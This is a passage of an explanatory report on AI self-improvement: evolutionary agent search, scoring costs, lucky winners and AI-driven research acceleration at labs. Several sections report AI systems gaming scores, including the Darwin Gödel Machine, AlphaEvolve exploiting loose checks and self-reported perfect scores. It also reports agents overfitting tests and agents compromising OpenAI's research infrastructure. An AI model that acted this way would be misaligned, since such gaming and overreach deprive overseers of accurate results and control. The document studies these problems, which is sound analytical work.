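The figure in the first row is low partly because it compares two versions produced during the search, while the other rows compare the first version with the last. Apart from that, the gains become less reliable the more the test differs from the practice.

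All three systems got better at a game called Sweepmine after practising on one called Hero, but they got worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine. Hyperagents that had practised on another game, Combat, did better at Farm than those that had practised on Farm itself. Two of the games had only five test tasks each, so some of these results may be luck.

On five of the six games, the best evolved agent also beat Codex, Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness, three general-purpose agents built by people. This is weak evidence that evolution outperforms human engineering, because only the evolved agents had practised on the games.

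Self-improvement in one area can also make an agent worse in another. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent with a general goal of improving itself raised its score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 65.2% to 73.2%, while its score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. Another agent, told to improve its knowledge, reached 88.0% on the factual test but fell to 53.0% on the science questions. A developer who measured only the skill that improved would have missed the loss in both cases.

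Xu and colleagues also examined the 915 changes that the three systems kept. About 88% were to prompts and memory, and the rest were to other parts of the harness. None altered the procedure for making improvements, even though hyperagents had permission to rewrite it. In the original hyperagent experiments, by contrast, changes to that procedure were the main source of the benefit on a new task.

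In a separate experiment on Combat, agents did make such changes when the researchers explicitly allowed them to. The human-built DeepSeek Harness started at 0.751. Self-editing raised its score to 1.207 when the improvement procedure was fixed and to 1.326 when the agent could change the procedure too. The gain with a fixed procedure was therefore about four fifths as large. This was one comparison on one game, so the exact share means little, but it shows that an agent can gain a great deal from rewriting its own code even when its improvement procedure stays the same.

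## Who scores the variants, and what scoring costs

An agent that can rewrite its own code still has to test which rewrites help. Selection can't favour a good variant until something has scored it, so the search can go no faster than the scoring. If the scores are wrong, selection favours the wrong variants.

### Five thousand evaluations

A search with 100 variants per generation and 50 generations needs 5,000 evaluations. If the variants are changes to a leading model's training recipe and each evaluation is a full training run, the search costs as much as training 5,000 leading models. Extra machines can train all 100 variants at once, but the generations have to run one after another. If a full run takes three months, 50 generations take twelve and a half years.

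Scoring can be slow even when the models are small. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a research agent testing one candidate at a time tests only about 1 to 20 a day on machine-learning tasks that need a lot of computing. At that rate, 5,000 evaluations would take between eight months and nearly 14 years.

The AIRA2 system evolves entries for data-science contests on eight GPUs at once. After three days, its entries ranked above 76% of human entries on average. When every attempt on the eight GPUs started from scratch, the figure was 65%, about the same as for evolution on a single GPU. Parallel scoring therefore helped much more when new variants could build on earlier winners.

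The usual way to reduce the computing needed is to score variants at a small scale. If each evaluation uses one ten-thousandth of the computing of a full run, all 5,000 together use half as much as a full run. But this only helps if the variants that score best at a small scale also score best at full scale.

### When small experiments predict large ones

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small models can show which training text will work better for larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 collections of text. When they compared two collections, the one that gave better results with 150 million weights also did so with a billion weights about 80% of the time. On several benchmarks, they predicted the winner more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the computing used for the billion-weight models, by measuring how much probability a small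 model gave to the right answers instead of counting how many it got right.

If scores at both sizes follow bell curves, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between the small-scale and full-scale scores. Selecting on the small-scale scores would then capture about 81% of the gain from selecting on the full-scale ones. Most developers would give up a fifth of the gain to score variants with 10,000 times less compute.

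However, a model with a billion weights is itself tiny compared with leading models. The 25 collections also differed in obvious ways, whereas a search that has been running for a while compares nearly equal variants. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, compares seven methods of choosing fine-tuning data. Of the 21 pairs of methods, 17 kept their order when the model grew from 1.5 billion weights to seven billion. The winner on the smaller model came second on the larger one by only 0.02 points, but the third-placed method fell to fifth.

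Small experiments can also pick the right variant but exaggerate its advantage. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same ranking of optimisers at 124 million and 210 million weights, but those sizes are close together. Across a wider range, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that the speed-up of the best optimisers over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Some advantages grow instead. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that most of the apparent benefit of a change to Muon came from poor tuning of the standard version, but that the small real benefit increased with model size.

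Poor tuning accounts for many of the failures. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the same text collection on a small model and found that slightly raising the learning rate reversed which one was better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At four million weights, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers had to try 256 settings at each size before small models accurately forecast the results of larger ones. If each variant in the 5,000-variant search needed that much tuning, the search would take as much compute as 128 full runs instead of half a run.

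Other remedies may need less compute. Wang and colleagues trained their small models with a very low learning rate, which raised the rank correlation between their results and those of carefully tuned larger models to above 0.95 across 23 data recipes. They tested this only for choosing data, so it may not work for architectures or optimisers. Some search results also transfer well to larger models without special precautions. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements for a small language model. Together, these improvements made a somewhat larger model 11% faster to train.

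Small experiments alone can't show whether their results will hold at full size. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a model with 67 billion weights whose developers predicted its performance using 1,000 times less computing, but points out that checking such predictions requires training larger models. A search can use small tests to discard most of its variants, but it still needs some large tests at the end.

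### Lucky winners

Even at the right scale, the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose a program can solve 70% of a huge set of tasks, and 100 changed copies are all equally good. If each copy attempts its own random sample of 100 tasks, chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best copy scores about 81% on average. The search appears to have improved the program by 11 points, but the whole gain is due to chance. With only five copies, the apparent gain would be about five points.

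Suppose one of the 100 copies really is better and can solve 75% of the tasks. It gets the top score only about one time in ten. The rest of the time, if the search keeps only the winner, every later variant descends from a copy that was no better than its parent. With 2,500 tasks per copy, the better one would win more than 99% of the time, but testing would cost 25 times as much.

The breeder's equation can predict the size of this illusion. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a version of the equation for AI systems that edit themselves, and tests it by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. After the first easy improvement, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites helped, depending on the model and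 task.

The table shows the results when a model with four billion weights started from instructions that were already competent. The two tasks were classifying general questions and classifying bank customers' queries. The real gain is the change in accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

| Task | Questions used for selection | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
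| General questions | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Bank queries | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Bank queries | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results, partly because they also rejected real improvements. A variant that scores well by luck may also cause real improvements to be rejected, since later variants have to beat its inflated score.

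Testing each variant more than once makes its score more reliable but takes more compute. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over programs that combine several small language models. The search tested each program once, on 25 problems per generation. Scores fell by 5% to 7% when averaged over five tests, and the best program did not come from the run with the highest single-test score.

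### The wrong target

More testing reduces luck but doesn't help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao add this case to their model of adaptation. In their example, the best probability of choosing action a jumps from 0.40 to 0.60. Suppose the evaluator favours variants close to 0.55 instead. The agent then approaches 0.55 just as fast as it would have approached the right value, and covers about nine tenths of the distance in six generations. Its growth regret, the shortfall in long-run growth, settles at

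0.6 log(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.005

and stays there. Testing more variants brings the agent to 0.55 sooner but doesn't change the 0.005.

This flawed evaluator still removed 94% of the initial regret of 0.081. A rough score can therefore be very useful early in a search and useless later. A worse evaluator does harm from the beginning. If it favoured 0.30, regret would rise to 0.19, more than twice its initial level, while the agent's measured performance kept improving.

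In the model, the population as a whole can recover because natural selection depends on how many offspring individuals have, not on the evaluator. But if the evaluator's target is 0.55 and one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour, that individual's descendants need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. A developer's search lacks even this slow correction if the same flawed evaluator also chooses which variants survive.

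Evolutionary programs have often exploited flawed scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from researchers. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. In another project, a program meant to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list every time, because the tests counted an empty list as correctly sorted.

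Fixing one loophole may expose another. A later researcher bred creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. This again produced tall towers, so the researcher instead scored the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures then evolved a heavy head on a long pole and tipped over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air without a jump.

Language models make the search better at finding loopholes as well as real improvements. One variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score without solving the underlying problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited scoring programs that checked a condition only approximately. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, one user described a program that redefined the "length" of a list. A separate AI critic caught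 many common loopholes before the searches began, but new ones still often appeared, and closing them took people a lot of work.

### Hidden tests

One remedy is to keep the test out of the agent's reach, as AIDE² did with its private scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the effect of doing this in AIRA2. When the agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores, their entries ranked above 57% of the human ones after one day and 56% after three. Those figures rose to 72% and 76% when a separate program scored every variant on the same hidden data. With self-reported scores, a bug sometimes gave a variant a perfect score, which ruined the rest of the search because no later variant could beat it.

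A search can still overfit to a hidden test by using it repeatedly. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent tried to predict AI models' scores on a full benchmark from a subset of its tasks. The agent saw only its average error on six models. Over 34 attempts, it reduced that error from 2.43 points to 0.01, while its error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

This happens less often than one might fear when the test is large. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight tasks, most with at least 5,000 test examples. The agents did as well when told only whether each new model beat the previous best as when they saw its exact score. A fresh agent could also largely reproduce the results from a description of 32 tokens (fragments of text), which is too short to contain many accidental details of the test. But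 when the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10% better on that data than on held-out data.

Hu and Tang recommend testing the starting version and the current one on questions that weren't used in selection. Testing with 64 questions took a tenth of the search's budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. This testing measures how much progress the search has made but doesn't help it make more.

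### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A fixed test eventually stops distinguishing good variants from better ones. According to Alex Iacob, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a self-improving agent can never become better than its test can measure. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026) proposes letting the evaluators evolve too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

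The system divides the search into periods. Within each period, a single, fixed AI evaluator scores all the agents, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system breeds rival evaluators and tests them against trusted answers, such as human decisions about which papers to accept. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it matches those answers better. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing scores from two evaluators would distort the search.

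Iacob and colleagues compared this with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. The evolved agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 75.0%, and the same language model in a standard harness solved 68.8%. DeepSWE already has reliable tests, and the evolving evaluator supplemented them by reviewing the code. Most accepted edits changed code that the programmer and reviewer shared, so improving one often improved the other.

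The evidence is weaker where no reliable test exists. Four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers written by one evolved agent, compared with 21.8% for the fixed search at a similar cost. The evolved agent still leads without the reviewer that evolved in the same system. But the reviewers' acceptance rates for its papers ranged from 2% to 81%, so acceptance by an AI reviewer is weak evidence of a paper's quality. On olympiad proofs, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of seven, against 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the evolved grader's marks, the two were practically tied, at 4.03 and 4.08.

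The method did correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, until the search found a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates. This reviewer agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, somewhat less often than the reviewer from the fixed search.

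Evaluators that evolve can therefore extend a search beyond what a fixed test allows, but they still depend on trusted answers, which mostly come from people. If agents write papers that are better than the human examples in ways those examples don't cover, testing evaluators against the examples can't show which one detects the improvement.

### Which work has good scores

Small programs such as chip kernels are the easiest part of AI development to score. A computer can compare a new kernel's answers with the old one's and time it directly, which helps explain AlphaEvolve's success there. Testing a harness also takes fairly little compute, though the results are noisy and may not carry over to other kinds of task. Changes to data, architecture and training take little compute to score on small models but a lot to confirm on large ones. Choices of research direction can hardly be scored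 at all, because their results may take months to arrive and depend on many other decisions.

Building a good scorer can take expert work. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), agents evolved programs that solve hard logic problems, but before evolution could begin, people had to build the program that checked the solutions. Any comparison between the search and engineers should include the time spent on that work.

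Engineers have the same shortage of good scores. Wang and colleagues say data teams at leading AI companies routinely rely on small models to choose training data, and Lourie and colleagues note that experiments cost more than the final training run. Engineers can also be misled, as when they compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that tuning only the learning rate could double the speed of one widely copied AdamW recipe.

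But engineers can examine how a variant gets its score. Anyone watching Sims's creatures could see that they were falling, not walking. Engineers can also look for a trend across model sizes instead of trusting one comparison. Lourie and colleagues did this to test whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each layer's main calculation, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that rescaling first worked better as models grew. Engineers who understand why a system is slow or inaccurate can also rule out most variants without testing them. NVIDIA's engineers did this when they used a few multiplications to redesign the expert layers of Nemotron 3 Super.

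## How fast developers improve AI, now that AI does much of the work

An evolved AI would have to beat the pace at which its developers could improve it by other means. One common measure of that pace is algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this amount halves every 7.8 months, the median across the ten statistical models that fitted best. That is nearly a threefold reduction each year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or from a 250-fold reduction each year to a 1.6-fold one.

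At the central estimate, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time equals about three and a half days of progress. The 11% that Karpathy's agent gained in two days equals five or six weeks, but it came from a small public training program, which probably had easier improvements left than a leading lab's program.

Progress is also more uneven than the average shows. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of computing, counted on a logarithmic scale, came from switching to the transformer from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one fragment at a time. If the total gain was 10,000-fold, for example, the transformer contributed a factor of about 760 and everything else a factor of 13. Most of the remainder came from a better way to divide computing power for training between a larger model and more text.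 A factor of 13 over a decade is only about 30% a year, so human-led research may have been much easier to outpace between the big ideas.

The gains from better algorithms also depend on the scale of training. For models trained with 10¹⁵ calculations, which take a modern chip a few seconds, all the innovations tested gave only about an eightfold gain in efficiency. At 10¹⁶ calculations, ten years of progress in algorithms may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. The usual estimate for the decade, 22,000-fold, applies only to much larger models. Some of the apparent gain from better ideas therefore comes from training with more computation, because the same ideas save a larger share of it at larger scales. In a search that scored its variants on tiny models, the transformer would have shown very little of its advantage.

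### What Claude does at Anthropic

These estimates mostly describe work that people did without much help from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

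Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of work if the company would never have spent that long on them.

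In a March 2026 poll, 130 research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what it would have been without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had criticised the survey behind an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and people's poor record at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The last objection applies equally to the March poll, and Anthropic itself cites METR's research on the problem.

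Tests with a fixed goal don't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

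Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the test gives no reason to expect a 52-fold saving in real training. The fourfold human speed-up also covers less than a day's work, and people can do far better with more time. In the nanoGPT speedrun, they eventually made a different training program 17 times as fast. The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence because the test did not change, and it is a large improvement for eleven months.

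Claude has also beaten researchers at a more open-ended task, which was roughly to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the performance of the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored about 23% in about a week, while a group of Claude agents scored 97%. The agents used about $18,000 of computing and ran for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys.

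Claude is weaker at judging which direction to take. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

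### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Amdahl's law explains much of the gap between code written and progress made. It is a rule from computing, which Anthropic also applies to its own organisation: the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

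Suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it instant. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the team finishes a project in 0.6 of the original time and works 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. If coding becomes only eight times as fast, the team works 1.54 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Four times as fast | Eight times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
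| 40% | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 3.08 | 4.71 | 10.00 |

Once coding is fast, developers gain little from speeding it up further and much more from using AI for other kinds of work. A team can't double its pace unless AI speeds up at least half of its work.

At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as engineers merged more code, and staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Automated review could partly ease the review bottleneck. Anthropic studied past incidents on its website and found that a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

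The formula applies only if a team keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but when coding takes less work, different tasks become worth doing. A team that once built one version of an experiment may now build five and learn more by comparing them, which could bring more progress than the formula allows. However, running five versions takes about five times the computing power, which AI cannot supply by writing code.

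### Twice the pace at one lab

The best outside evidence about overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

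The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs.

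Progress can also speed up because a company hires more people or buys more chips. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses METR's figures to estimate how much AI contributes to this speed-up. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Because this estimate is calculated from METR's figures, it carries all their uncertainty. The result still surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large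 by November 2026.

The same figures suggest that Anthropic has not reached Bostrom's crossover, after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. AI contributes 0.7 of a total pace of 1.9, or nearly two fifths. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the share would be about half.

The evidence behind these numbers is hard for outsiders to check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The published evidence depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores don't fit that conclusion.

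Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026, the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a different impression than the private estimate would have.

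The length of the tasks that AI can complete also points to acceleration. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, 1.75 times as fast. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours.

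### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training, and faster research improves only the methods. If methods normally account for half of the progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

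Finding better methods takes computing power as well as researchers' time, because ideas need testing. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally. If computing power is fixed, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. With less extreme assumptions, Cotra gets about four to nine times as much. The multiple needed today is probably higher, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra estimates roughly ten.

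Ten times the labour means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, not that there are ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times faster, which is close to this figure, though such estimates tend to be too high. Cotra stresses that the true number could be well above or below ten.

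By the same formula, if the staff in the March poll really were producing four times as much, better methods would have arrived twice as fast and overall progress would have been about 1.5 times as fast. Researchers can therefore feel that they are working four times as fast even when the company's gain is fairly modest.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the lab credited that to more computing power and organisational investment.

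The lab's finding is striking because AI writes about the same share of Google's code as Claude writes of Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts Google's share at 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. Google also said that agents and engineers had completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Yet about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies report very different effects on their progress despite similar shares of AI-written code, so the share is a poor guide to how fast a lab is progressing.

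A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more enthusiastic account. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

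Both statements could be true. AI might do a lot of useful work while progress stays on its old trend, if each step has become harder and the lab would have slowed down without AI. The situation may also have changed within weeks. But the October finding is better evidence about speed, because it compares progress with an earlier rate and the interview remark does not.

OpenAI reports how much work it gives to agents but doesn't estimate how much faster its models improve as a result. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

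By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may also achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

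OpenAI's other figures show how much the agents still depend on people. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI says overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in these measures.

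Agents have also delayed OpenAI's work. In July 2026, the company discovered that some of them had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Any calculation of how much agents speed up research should subtract the time people spend containing them and repairing the damage.

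### Engineering and selection

Most of the AI work in these reports is ordinary engineering. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The whole job took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude used trial and error to find the cause of a fault, rather than breeding a population of systems and keeping the ones that scored best.

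Anthropic's training-speed test is closer to evolution because Claude repeatedly rewrites the code and times it, much like autoresearch. The agents' work on weak supervision is closer still. They tried many approaches in parallel, scored them and shared their findings, so a good idea could spread between lines of work. However, Anthropic does not describe a rule for copying the best approaches and dropping the rest, and the agents chose their next experiments by reasoning about earlier ones.

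None of the three companies says what share of its progress comes from evolutionary search. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and an evolutionary search could fall under several of these. In January 2026, most of the work was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring training runs had also grown notably. This suggests agents mostly take over tasks researchers already had.

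Anthropic's case for further acceleration relies on something like selection. Anthropic argues that big ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and that developers make most of the progress in between incrementally, by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at this cycle. As trials take fewer resources, engineers can test more variants and spend less time working out in advance which will succeed, so their work becomes more like an evolutionary search. AI development may therefore come to rely more on selection even if no lab decides to replace its engineers with an evolutionary program.

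An evolutionary loop improves when its language model proposes better changes, but engineers can use the same model to write code, run experiments and diagnose faults. Weco's loop used a newer model than the engineers had for most of their two years. It wouldn't have that advantage over engineers who start today. To stay ahead of engineers who use the same models, a loop has to gain more from each new model than they do.

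## Whether each improvement makes the next come faster

An AI that improves itself slowly at first could still overtake its developers if each improvement made the next come sooner. People who expect this often cite humans as a precedent. Natural selection produced humans, whose learning and culture then advanced far faster than selection could have advanced them.

### The precedent of human evolution

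Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known version of this argument. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to find food, make simple tools and deal with rivals. It never selected for skill at physics, yet humans, whose brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that human intelligence evolved under fairly steady selection, with no sign that each gain required exponentially more selection than the last. In 2022, Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new fields in the same way. In this analogy, AI training corresponds to natural selection, and it eventually produces a system whose own thinking and learning add abilities much faster than further training could.

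The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the human jump had a specific cause, which AI training lacks. Most of what an animal learns dies with it. By Pope's rough numbers, a brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. Culture allowed people to keep some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, the jump happened because people stopped losing nearly everything they had learned, and it didn't require human brains to suddenly become better at learning.

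Ordinary AI training has no loss on that scale to repair, because gradient descent accumulates all its updates in one set of weights. But labs do discard many experimental networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. If a lab could reuse everything its experimental networks had learned, it would have about ten times as much training to draw on, which would be a large gain but far less than 100,000-fold.

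Some evolutionary methods recreate the gap. Real and colleagues trained 20,000 networks from scratch in an architecture search and passed on only their layouts, so each child had to relearn what its parent had learned. If networks in such a search began passing on what they learned, progress could jump as it did for humans. Population-based training leaves no room for that jump because the copies already inherit trained weights. The human precedent therefore fits an AI bred by slow selection over short-lived learners much better than it fits a modern language model.

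Several people have challenged Pope's account. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody understands the rise of human culture well enough to draw such firm conclusions from it. Chimpanzees, whales and songbirds also pass on learned behaviour, and none has had an industrial revolution, so passing on learning can't be the whole explanation. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, emphasises that people can learn without a teacher. They work out new ideas, keep the good ones and build on them for centuries, whereas language models learn mostly from ideas that people have already worked out. An AI that could make discoveries and build on them by itself might still improve itself faster than its training improves it.

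Today's AI also retains less than Pope's argument suggests. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it loses what it works out during a task unless something saves it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes "scientific amnesia" in automated research, where results improve from one project to the next but knowledge of how to do research doesn't accumulate. An agent that keeps notes or edits its own harness can recover some of this loss, as the evolved hyperagents did.

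Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or seeking out their own training data. But these mechanisms differ from the one that produced the human jump, so we can infer little from the history of our species about how fast they would work.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what caused the jump, it shows that humans could overtake natural selection, which is much easier than overtaking engineers. Selection was very slow, adding only about 0.03 bits per generation in Worden's example of a new sense organ. An AI's developers, by contrast, learn within their own lifetimes, share a culture, and can copy anything useful that the AI discovers.

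### The time between doublings

A more direct approach is to ask how hard AI research becomes as it advances. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) does this using a model that economists developed for technological progress in general. The model's output is software efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the compute. Its key quantity is the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

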